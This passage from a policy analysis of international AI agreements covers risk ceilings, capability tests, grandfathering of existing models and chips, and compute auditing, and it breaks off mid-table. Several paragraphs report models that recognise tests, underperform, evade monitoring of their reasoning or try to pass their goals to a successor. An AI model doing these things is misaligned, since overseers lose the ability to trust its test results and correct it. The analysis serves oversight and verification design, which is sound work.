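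The estimate also depends on which models investigators can see. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. According to the Institute for Progress, Epoch AI's benchmarking had shown no recent speedup as of August. An inspector without access to internal models could have concluded that progress was not accelerating.

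Under an earlier policy, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain capability level unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge, partly because an executive saw little sense in making it alone while competitors raced ahead. A treaty would remove much of that objection by holding competitors to the same rule. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged a problem that a treaty would not remove, which is that its thresholds had not produced agreement about how risky particular models were.

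### A ceiling on estimated risk

AI Futures Project derives its ceiling of about 1% a month from a hypothetical example. In it, assessors expect that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work would take 18 months at full speed. These assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75%, and think regulation could reduce it to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, AI Futures Project calculates an average of roughly 1% per company per month.

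The figures fit if the transition still takes 18 months. Three companies would then each run a 1% risk every month, or 54 times in total, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%. But the ceiling would probably slow the companies down. If the transition took 30 months and every company used its full allowance, the chance would rise to 60%. With six companies over the original 18 months, it would be 66%. A treaty meant to keep the chance near 40% would therefore need a risk budget for the whole period, and a newcomer could get a share only if the others gave up some of theirs.

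Even a 1% risk is far higher than other industries accept. AI Futures Project notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Yet the group thinks companies might find 1% extremely difficult to meet while AI is changing so fast.

Each assessor would have an employee's level of access to a company and would estimate its risk over a specific future period. The government would then take a weighted average, using the same weights for every company. Suppose three assessors estimate 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%. With weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, the average is 0.88% and the company passes. With equal weights, it is 1.23% and the company fails. Using the same weights for every company stops the government from adjusting them to hurt one company, but the government could still choose assessors whose opinions it already knew.

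Assessors who agree about everything a company is doing could also disagree about the risk because they started from different estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models what happens when developers move computing power from customers to safety research. In that model, one such policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting estimate. Two assessors with those starting estimates would still differ by a factor of more than three after accounting for the policy.

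AI Futures Project sees practical limits too. The ceiling would require numerical estimates, and METR's existing risk report, for example, contains none. A monthly estimate might leave out slower dangers, such as a rival stealing the model, and give companies little reason to invest in long-term safety research.

The group worries that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power applies to all frontier companies equally, and a violation is fairly easy to prove. But if an assessor reports 1.4% instead of 0.9%, nobody can prove that the judgement was biased. In an international agreement, states could obstruct each other's companies in the same way.

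The ceiling does give companies credit for precautions that don't count under simpler rules. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor could lower its estimated risk by withdrawing the model, but it would get no credit for this under a rule on compute shares. But as long as credible assessors can differ this much, the estimates seem better suited to deciding which companies need closer inspection than which may operate.

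### Objections to testing, and possible replies

Testing may come too late to prevent a dangerous model, and the test can go wrong, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face breach. Inspectors could instead test the copies that developers save during training, first using a compute threshold to decide which runs to watch. Zvi writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has also suggested tracking the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a developer can calculate it before the later stages of training.

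Tests during training would need a safety margin. Zvi reports in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the final one. Such tests therefore can't guarantee that a developer will stop in time, which makes them a weak basis for a ban on creating dangerous models. This limitation matters much less for a rule about releasing a model or using it for research, because the model would already exist.

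Results also depend on how hard the tester tries and what counts as success. METR estimated that the early Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. At an 80% success rate, the figure fell to under four hours. A treaty would have to specify the success rate, the tools, the number of attempts and the budget. Epoch AI uses a model's highest score across different settings (*Included benchmarks*). This also makes sense for dangerous abilities, since an attacker who can try many times may need to succeed only once.

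Developers have a reason to score low if a high score brings restrictions. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect deliberate underperformance by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities. They could also use AI to search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to fail. If the scores appear in a public index, developers also have some reason to score high, because customers might avoid a model with poor results, but this doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally.

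Models themselves may make their capability or risk harder to measure. OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being tested than it had with GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the newer model was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. A model could therefore score misleadingly low even if nobody at the company intended it. Comparing test results with records of the model's ordinary work would help expose this.

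Capability tests become less useful as AI systems improve, and some are faulty from the start. Mythos Preview was already at the upper end of what METR could measure. Epoch AI found errors in about 40% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics. In October, Epoch AI looked at eight benchmarks and rated one as verified and three as flawed. It lacked the information to judge the other four.

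An index can outlast its benchmarks because new ones replace them. But Epoch AI scores a model only if at least four of its benchmark results fall between 10% and 90%, so a model that did almost perfectly on every benchmark might get no score at all. A treaty should treat such a model as above the threshold. A model designed only for biology might also lack a score because it couldn't take enough of the tests, so an index would need a separate rule for specialised models.

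A capability test stays useful for longer as a pass mark than as a way to rank models. Once models can break into a well-defended network, the test no longer shows which is the best hacker, but a clause that covers every model that passes doesn't require a ranking. The pass mark needs revising only if defences improve or the drafters chose a network that was too easy to break into.

Trust is the hardest problem for an international agreement. China would have no reason to accept the NSA's word about a test it couldn't see. The ECI is more open, since its code is public and any government could repeat the calculation. Still, Epoch AI is an American organisation, and Google DeepMind funded and helped write the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI has full rights over the index, but that might not reassure a rival government.

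Each side could write half of the tasks, and both could supervise the test. Alternatively, each side could run its own tests and the higher score would count, though either could then exaggerate the abilities of the other's models. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways of checking compliance. AI Futures Project expects the two governments to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than the United States would have choosing its own.

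### Where a test does better than compute

Capability tests work best on models that already exist. A good test would have identified GPT-5 as more capable than GPT-4.5, despite its smaller training compute. It could also clear a huge model that turned out to be harmless. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that its strictest duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, because the law is aimed at the most advanced capabilities. A test could keep the focus on those capabilities as larger training runs become common.

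A capability threshold needs less adjustment than a compute limit, because the hacking-test score that triggers restrictions can stay the same when better algorithms let developers reach it with less compute. The threshold can also apply to a stolen model, which should perform about as well on the thief's servers as on the developer's.

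## Deciding what happens to existing systems, chips and projects

When an agreement takes effect, some models will already exceed its limit, whether that limit is a compute threshold or a capability test. Other models will still be in training, and companies will own chips they bought for training runs that the agreement prohibits. Drafters can exempt some or all of these models, training runs and chips, which is known as grandfathering, or apply the new rule to them.

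Suppose an agreement requires a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Company A already sells such a model, Company B is 80% of the way through training one, and Company C plans to start next spring. Drafters have five main options for Company A's model:

| Option | What happens to Company A's model | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | It never needs a licence | Company A, especially if licences are hard to get |
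| Exemption until a date | It needs a licence in, say, two years | Company A for two years, and customers who would otherwise lose the model overnight |
| Freeze at the present level | It stays on sale, but nobody may train a larger one | Company A, which keeps its lead, though everyone saves the cost of racing |
| Retroactive duties | It must meet the licence conditions now | Company C, which can compete on the same terms |
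| Removal | Company A must withdraw it | Companies with nothing to withdraw, and rivals outside the agreement |

A permanent exemption for a model is worth less than the permanent status of the nuclear-weapon states, because models become outdated. If Company C can get a licence, it will probably overtake Company A's exempt model within a year or two. But if the regulator rarely grants licences, the exempt model could remain the best in the world for as long as the agreement lasts.

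### How the EU treats older models

Paragraph 3 of the EU AI Act's *Article 111* temporarily exempts existing general-purpose models. Companies that put a model on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed other parts of the article in July 2026, but not this paragraph.

A model released on August 1, 2025 therefore had two years to comply, while one released the next day had to comply immediately. The difference was smaller in practice, because the European Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking these rules until August 2026.

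The exemption covers a model for its whole life, which the European Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run. Only a fresh pre-training run gives the company a new model, while outsiders who modify the old one are subject to the one-third rule. This can have strange results:

- A company released a model in May 2025 that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In 2026 it adds 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The model is still exempt until August 2027.
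- An outsider takes the original model and adds 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. This is more than a third of the original compute, so the outsider has a new model and must comply at once.
- A rival trained a model from scratch with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and released it in September 2025. It also had to comply at once.

The company that has done the most additional training has the longest to comply. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, criticises part of this mismatch, namely that the original model is exempt while a modified version released after the cutoff is not.

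Even in 2027, older models won't have to meet every duty in full. The Commission does not expect a company to retrain a model, or make it unlearn data, if that is impossible or if the company no longer has the relevant information about its training data. The company must disclose and justify the gap. A treaty would need a similar concession, since nobody can record a training run that is already over. But a company can still test an older model and guard its weights.

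Article 111 takes almost the opposite approach to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for use by public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. The European Union's 2026 regulation explains that one unit lawfully on the market before the rules start to apply exempts every later unit of the same type, as long as the design stays the same.

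The same regulation postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Because the exemption depends on the start date, companies got another 16 to 24 months to launch systems that may never have to comply. Negotiators who postpone a treaty's start date to make it less burdensome could likewise increase the number of exempt systems.

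### A naval freeze and an unfinished battleship

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning expensive new battleships. When their delegates met in Washington on November 12, 1921, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building at once, scrap nearly all the unfinished ships and many old ones, and start no new ones for ten years.

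The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty the following February. It capped their fleets of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of about 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.7 : 1.7. Japan had wanted 70% of the American figure but accepted 60%, partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications at many of their Pacific bases.

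The argument over the ratio was partly about how to count unfinished ships. The American delegates wanted to count them in proportion to the work already done. Japanese naval experts wanted to count only ships that were ready to fight, which would have improved Japan's position.

The hardest case was the *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship with 16-inch guns. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as an unfinished ship. Japan replied that the *Mutsu* was complete, since the navy had commissioned it on October 24, 19 days before the conference opened. Giving it up would also have been unpopular in Japan, where even schoolchildren had donated towards its cost.

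Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship. In return, the United States completed two more battleships with 16-inch guns, the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*, and Britain built two new ones, the *Nelson* and the *Rodney*. Both countries gave up older ships in exchange. Hughes' original plan would have left the world with two battleships carrying 16-inch guns, but the bargain over the *Mutsu* raised that number to seven.

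Other unfinished ships were not spared. The battleship *Washington* was about 76% complete when the US Navy sank it as a target in 1924. The naval treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name, as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes. That document, written to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier version of Scher and colleagues' draft AI agreement. A list of names takes longer to negotiate than a general rule about unfinished ships, but it prevents a dispute like the one over the *Mutsu* after the signing.

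### A training run under way on the day of signature

Company B's run raises the same problem as the *Mutsu*. The company has spent most of the money and has nothing to sell. If the agreement lets it finish, a competitor that is 60% of the way through its own run will want permission too, and a third company may ask to start one as compensation. An exception for one run could easily lead to three or four new models above the limit.

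Unlike a battleship without guns, which can't fight, an unfinished training run has already produced usable copies of the model. A copy saved 80% of the way through training may be nearly as capable as the finished model would have been, although the last stages sometimes add a lot. Company B therefore loses less by stopping the run than a navy lost by scrapping a battleship, but stopping also removes less of the danger. To freeze capability at its present level, the agreement would also have to control the saved copies. For example, inspectors from both sides could hold them in encrypted storage that neither side could open alone.

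Scher and colleagues' draft would halt any training run above its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and let it resume only with the approval of the agreement's technical body. The draft is less clear about runs below that limit. It treats all training of an AI "created before this Agreement entered into force" as further training of an old model, which it limits to 10²³ FLOP, but it doesn't define when a model has been created.

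A training run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP might be half complete when the agreement takes effect. If the model counts as new, the whole run is below the limit and inspectors could approve the rest. If it counts as an existing model, the developer may add only 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of what remains. A sentence in the definitions saying whether partly trained models count as new or existing would settle this.

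The SALT I agreement of 1972, which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers, had looser rules for unfinished projects. The two countries could complete land-based launchers that they had begun by July 1, five weeks after the signing. This avoided an argument about how complete each launcher was, but it left time to begin new ones. If an AI agreement allowed the same five weeks, frontier developers could start several training runs if they had the chips ready.

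The EU's duties apply to training runs that were already under way, but they don't require anyone to stop training. A company that was training a model with systemic risk on August 2, 2025 had two weeks to notify the Commission. If it expected trouble meeting the other duties, it was supposed to explain how and when it would comply. The Commission promised particular consideration for companies that had never released such a model.

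### Deployed models above the limit

Scher and colleagues' draft leaves existing models in use, including those above 10²⁴ FLOP. Removing a model that millions of people use would be disruptive.

Exempting existing models makes sense only if they are safe enough to run. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, an agreement would have to control use as well as training, but their framework focuses on training. OpenAI has since rated two of its models "Critical" for cybersecurity. A blanket exemption for all models that exist at signing therefore looks riskier than it did in 2025, and will look riskier still if negotiations take another year. A safer version would exempt existing models from the ban on training but require their developers to pass the same safety tests as everyone else.

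An exemption for an existing model could also cover a growing number of copies. The naval treaty let Japan keep one ship, the *Mutsu*, but a company with an exempt model could run 10,000 copies this year and a million the next, and each could do the work of a hacker or a researcher. The EU's rule that one unit exempts all later units would be very generous if a treaty applied it to frontier models. If the danger grows with the number of copies, drafters could limit the exemption to the amount of computing power the company was using to run the model on the reference date.

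### Unreleased internal models

The EU's exemption depends on a model being on the market. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for a product or service that the company provides to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helped a company's own researchers would probably not qualify. If the company had trained that model in early 2025 and released it that October, the company would have got no extra time.

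If a treaty offered a much larger benefit under the same rule, companies would have a reason to rush models out, as they would under any cutoff based on public release. Scher and colleagues' definition avoids this because it covers any AI created before the agreement took effect, released or not, though developers could still backdate models they finished later. The agreement could give developers 30 days to declare every model above the limit, with a fingerprint of its weights, and treat any model that appears later as illegal. Developers would have a good reason to declare models they could then keep, but also a good reason to hide any they would have to delete. A somewhat generous exemption may therefore give inspectors a more complete list than a strict rule would.

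The exemption also doesn't have to cover every use. In the version from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international agency would control or ban research that improves the methods for building frontier models. A company could then sell an exempt internal model to customers but couldn't freely use it to design a successor, even though it probably built the model for that purpose.

### Published weights

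A treaty cannot remove a model from use once its developer has published the weights, because neither the developer nor a government can get every copy back. It could make websites stop hosting the weights, which would keep them from casual users, but anyone who had already downloaded them could still use them.

Scher and colleagues accept this and limit only how much further training people may give them. The largest group of chips their draft leaves unmonitored would need about six months to use up the 10²³ FLOP allowance. The limit should therefore prevent very large modifications outside monitored data centres.

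A limit on training compute would do much less about small modifications than about large ones. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases in which institutions fine-tuned published models and quickly made material changes to their capabilities, using fairly little data and far less than a third of the original compute. If a published model is one small modification away from being dangerous, no limit on training compute is likely to keep it safe.

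China's draft export controls, proposed on October 16, 2026, also treat publication as irreversible. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers.

Exempting published weights makes sense for export controls, since requiring a licence to export a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing. But if a treaty copied the exemption without a cutoff date, a developer could escape its restrictions, such as a ban on selling a model, by publishing the weights first. That would be worse than letting the developer sell the model. The exemption should cover only weights that were public before the talks began. For later models, the treaty could prohibit publication and hold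 developers liable for violations, even though the weights would stay in circulation.

### Chips already bought

Unlike weights, chips can't be copied, so they are easier to deal with. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, each country would have 120 days from the date it took effect to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility and register it, with serial numbers where available. Breaking up a cluster to get under the limit would be a violation. Countries would need approval to move chips, and broken chips would count as working until their destruction was certified.

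Owners could otherwise keep their chips and use them to run existing models. The naval treaty similarly let each country convert two ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers. The United States converted the battlecruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. A data centre is easier to convert than a battlecruiser, but also easier to convert back to training. If inspectors couldn't tell whether a cluster was training a new model or running an old one, the version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have the owner switch it off.

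The 120-day deadline is a weak point. In that time, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40 times the limit for a new model. The training would be illegal from the first day, but inspectors might not yet know where the chips were. A shorter deadline for listing the locations of the largest clusters, perhaps two weeks, would reduce the problem, and the full 120 days could still be allowed for moving the chips.

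Scher and colleagues also considered the objection that letting chips exist at all is too risky. If governments destroyed the existing chips and dismantled the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them. If the chips remained, that country might be able to train a dangerous model before others could react. They chose the more permissive rule so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to make up for the shorter warning time.

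Their choice favours whoever owns the most chips. A country with two million would keep ten times the computing power of one with 200,000, and could restart with that advantage if the agreement collapsed. A government could reduce the gap by buying and destroying some chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take over private chips under the Fifth Amendment, which requires fair compensation.

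### Discouraging a rush before the deadline

An exemption for existing systems, chips and projects, like a cutoff date announced in advance, rewards companies for rushing to buy chips, start training runs and release models. The size of the reward depends on how long the exemption lasts and what it allows.

The EU's newest exemption gives companies very little reason to rush out systems before the cutoff. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial, and those with systems on the market before August 2, 2026 got four extra months to comply. The official text appeared on July 24, only nine days before the cutoff, though companies could have anticipated it because two EU data-protection bodies had published an opinion on the proposal in January. Even with more notice, a four-month delay in labelling isn't worth a hurried launch. Companies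 would have a good reason to hurry if launching early let them keep a model that nobody else was allowed to build.

Setting the *reference date in the past* removes this reward for models and training runs, as it did for nuclear tests. It is harder to apply to chips because companies order them long before delivery. If the agreement counts only chips delivered by the date, it penalises a company that signed an ordinary contract a year earlier. If it also counts chips on order, companies that suspect an agreement is coming can place enormous orders and cancel them later. Hughes' delegation refused to count warships that existed only on paper. An AI agreement could likewise refuse to count undelivered chips, but refund the deposits on orders placed before the talks.

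A *standstill* is a promise not to expand while talks continue. International law already provides a weak version, because a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose before it takes effect. That rule doesn't cover the months before signing, when companies would be rushing to expand. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union adopted a standstill before signing in late 1958, when they suspended nuclear tests while negotiating a test ban. The suspension lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but France was not part of it and exploded its first bomb in 1960.

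For AI, each government could promise that no developer under its jurisdiction would start a training run larger than that developer's largest completed run. The leader would then have little reason to drag out the talks, since it could not use the time to get further ahead. But developers with smaller models could be stuck well behind the leader for as long as the talks lasted. A single limit for all developers would let them catch up in the meantime, though the leader would then be the one in a hurry to finish.

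An exemption that *lapses on modification* makes an early start less valuable, because the developer can't keep improving the exempt model without losing the exemption. Article 111 has this condition for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. The naval treaty similarly limited changes to the battleships that countries kept. Countries could rebuild them to protect against aircraft and submarines, but could add no more than 3,000 tons to each, and the treaty forbade most changes to armour and main guns.

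Developers would similarly need to be able to fix security flaws and improve safeguards without losing an exemption. Scher and colleagues' allowance of 10²³ FLOP leaves room for these changes, but small modifications can also add dangerous abilities. Drafters could therefore end the exemption when a model exceeds the compute allowance or does substantially better on a test of dangerous abilities than it did on the reference date.

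A fixed end date for an agreement has a similar effect. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers who are confident the agreement will expire then can spend the time before it preparing to expand. They could stockpile chips and plan large training runs without breaking a limit on training. Finke suggests that the limits might have to cover these preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

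## Checking who is on which side of the line

An exemption for models or chips that existed on a reference date works only if someone can establish what existed then. Under every other kind of definition, inspectors also need evidence of whether a developer is covered, and the developer usually holds most of that evidence.

If a status brings privileges, developers have reason to exaggerate their claim to it, so inspectors should look for forged evidence. If it brings duties, developers have reason to hide whatever would qualify them, so inspectors should look for missing evidence.

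| Type of definition | Evidence that would settle an actor's status | Who holds it | How an actor could hide its status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Dated training records, a published fingerprint of the weights, a public release | The developer; anyone, for fingerprints and releases | Backdate a later model, or fail to declare an earlier one |
| Training compute | Chip sales, electricity use, usage logs, inspection of the hardware | Chip sellers, power companies, cloud providers, the developer | Use chips that inspectors don't know about, or leave part of the training out of the count |
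| Capability | Supervised tests of the developer's strongest model | The developer and any outside testers | Withhold the strongest model, or make it underperform |
| Company size | Audited accounts, tax filings, ownership records | The company, its accountants, tax authorities | Book revenue or spending in another firm |
| Activity | Job logs, code, transcripts, interviews with staff | The developer and its employees | Label restricted work as something else, or have an outside firm do it |

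Company size seems the easiest to prove because accountants already check it, but two honest companies can add up their revenue differently. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report from October that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, when a figure of about $70 billion had been circulating. Investors had raised OpenAI's figure to compare it with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't. The difference doesn't matter for a company a hundred times over a $500 million threshold, but a company with $400 million in direct sales and $200 million through partners would be over the threshold by Anthropic's method and under it by OpenAI's.

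Companies with investors already risk punishment for making false statements. The enforcement director of the US securities regulator said in October that the agency was monitoring what AI companies disclose, according to Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026). This deterrent doesn't apply to government laboratories, because they have no investors.

Evidence of capability is less dependable because testers can test only the models they are shown, and those models may detect the test. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that, about half the time, OpenAI's Astra could detect that it was in a test.

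### Following the chips

Compute leaves more evidence than the alternatives, and different organisations hold different parts of that evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things inspectors could measure, including a chip's operations per second, its memory and its connections to other chips.

The evidence starts with chip sales, but a seller that knows who bought its chips does not necessarily know who uses them. Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026) describes this problem in US export controls. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly cover rented computing power. Data centres in Southeast Asia bought large numbers of chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. The sales records would list a Malaysian data centre as the buyer and might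 not mention the Chinese laboratory using the chips. The US tightened its rules in November 2026 to stop this.

Sales records therefore work best for checking a company that buys its chips from a foreign supplier. They are much less useful for checking a state with its own chip factories, because that state also controls the records. Inspectors in such a state would have to count chips as they left the factory.

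*Electricity and location* are harder for a state to control, since another country can photograph a data centre from space without its permission. The 10,000 H100 chips that could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days would draw roughly 14 megawatts, including cooling. That is more than 10,000 American homes use, but many factories need as much, so a site of this size might not stand out. A cluster ten times larger would be much easier to spot.

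A site's power use puts an upper limit on how much computation its chips could have done, though it doesn't show what they were computing. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost four months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. If the site had been running for only two months and the developer had access to no other chips, the developer could not have trained a model with that much compute. It is easier to use electricity records to clear a developer in this way than to prove a violation.

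Usage logs record how many chips a job used and for how long. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has its own copy of these logs. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that providers could probably notice a customer splitting up its work to stay below a compute threshold. Governments may find it easier to obtain these logs than to read a customer's files. *Compute Monitoring*, an analysis of US law, suggests that measurements of computing use may have less privacy protection than encrypted content, and that a duty to disclose routine compute data would probably survive a free-speech challenge, whereas a duty to make subjective reports might not. A US law could therefore be safer from such a challenge if it required a count of operations rather than an opinion about what the research was for.

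Logs are weak evidence against a state, which can order a cloud provider or its own laboratory to falsify them.

The last step is *inspection*, in which people visit the site, count the chips and compare the count with the other records. A government can use a court order to enter a company's data centre, but inspecting another country's sites requires that country's consent, which it can withdraw. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but neither could check the other's compliance as thoroughly as before.

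Logs, power bills and chip sales records are more convincing together, because a company that falsified its logs would also have to make them match the records of the power company and the chip seller. A state, however, might control the laboratory, the power company and the chip factory, and could make all their records agree. An agreement between rival states therefore needs some evidence from outside the inspected state's control, such as satellite images, foreign sales records or measurements from the other side's own equipment.

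### Dean and Larsen's audit of computing use

Counting chips is enough to verify a limit on their number, but a rule that divides compute between research and customers also requires evidence of how the chips were used. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose collecting this evidence through "verified compute allocation disclosures."

Under the proposal, a company would first log every job in a database, along with its GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), chip type and time. The entry for a research job would also identify its owner, code and data, and link to any further jobs or AI agents it started. The entry for a customer's job would show the model, the amount of text and whether any of the output was later used in training. The company would also keep the transcript, unless it had agreed with the customer to store nothing.

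Next the company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. AI systems and human reviewers would classify the jobs together, counting a job as capabilities research if it made models any more capable, even if it also made them safer. The company would estimate separately how many chips were idle, including spares and new machines not yet in use.

The company would then publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that isn't pacing uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training data. It uses another 19% to serve customers, 4% to check for misuse and 4% for other research, and leaves 7% idle. With pacing, the share for capabilities falls to 20%.

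Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides an outside auditor's job into checking that the compute the auditor can see matches the company's claims, and checking that there is no compute the auditor can't see. The disclosures would help with the first check by describing a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classified as something other than capabilities research. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to appear. If 10% of the compute in this category were misclassified, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project, though somebody would still have to recognise it from its description. If only 2% were misclassified, the chance would be 45%.

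Dean and Larsen want companies to be liable for false disclosures. Companies would first disclose the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or under a dedicated regulation. Dean and Larsen expect this to make chief executives and boards check the numbers themselves, for fear of signing something untrue. But they acknowledge that executives might lie anyway, or that employees might conspire without the executives' knowledge.

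People inside the company could help expose this. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes Amodei's call for independent evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access to AI companies. AI Futures Project thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might even be enough to verify how companies divide their compute, if governments were willing to impose harsh penalties.

The auditors would need checking too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for credible oversight of auditors and rapid growth in their numbers. It also proposes standard levels of assurance, so that readers know what an audit can and can't establish. A treaty could specify the level it requires, so that a company couldn't present a quick review of its paperwork as proof that it had no hidden chips.

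### What the 6% estimate assumes

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. This figure assumes that companies accept the measures and that the measures work, and it comes from an argument about possible attacks on the system, not from a trial in which auditors tried to catch a cheating company. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

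A treaty that used the figure would also have to state what it is 6% of. The blog version discusses a 15% cap on capabilities research. If the error were six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. If it were 6% of the reported amount, the true share would be at most 15.9%. The larger error might be tolerable for a rule meant to cut research from 66% to 15%, but not for one meant to distinguish 15% from 20%.

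### Why capabilities research is hard to certify

An operation count has some ambiguities, and Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that unclear accounting rules create loopholes. But drafters can settle most of the ambiguities in advance, for instance by stating whether the count includes operations used to generate synthetic data. Two auditors with the same logs and rules should then arrive at nearly the same number.

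Two parties could have the same logs and still disagree about what counts as capabilities research, because that depends on what the work leads to. Suppose a team uses a million GPU-hours to build a program that spots mistakes in AI-written code. The team says the program is for safety monitoring, and the auditor accepts that purpose. Three months later, another team uses the program to grade a new model's answers during training, and the model becomes much better at programming. The original log was accurate, but the million GPU-hours now look like capabilities research.

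Dean and Larsen admit that they can't give a precise definition, but argue that the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with the compute it classifies as something else. The difficulty is then estimating those gains. AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could estimate them directly by working out how much a company would benefit from applying any discoveries from its safety research to its best models. The size of the safety allocation could then depend on these estimates.

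Auditors don't have to settle every case. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether those are capabilities research. A few huge training runs are easier to classify than thousands of small experiments, though researchers may find better algorithms through the small experiments. American and Chinese auditors might also classify the same project differently in good faith, and each side would suspect the other of favouring its own companies. A treaty could reduce these disputes by counting doubtful projects as capabilities research unless both sides agreed otherwise, though this would also restrict some useful safety work.

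### Measurement error and a reporting band

Even when everyone agrees on what to count, inspectors may have to estimate it from incomplete records. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard error of 20%, so that about two-thirds of estimates fall within 20% of the true figure.

A developer that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is within the limit, but it will appear to be over if the estimate is more than 11% too high (0.56 standard errors), which happens about 29% of the time. A developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has broken the limit, but it will appear to be under if the estimate is more than 17% too low (0.83 standard errors), which happens about 20% of the time.

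If inspectors acted only on estimates above 1.4 × 10²⁵, they would almost never accuse the law-abiding developer, but the one at 1.2 × 10²⁵ would escape 80% of the time.

A reporting band handles this better. The agreement could keep the limit at 10²⁵ and require a closer audit of anyone whose first estimate is above 7 × 10²⁴. The first estimate would then decide only who gets the audit, and being in the band would not be a violation. If the closer audit had a standard error of 5%, because auditors could see the complete logs and count the chips, the chances would be:

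| True training compute | First estimate is over the limit | First estimate leads to an audit | Closer audit finds it over the limit |
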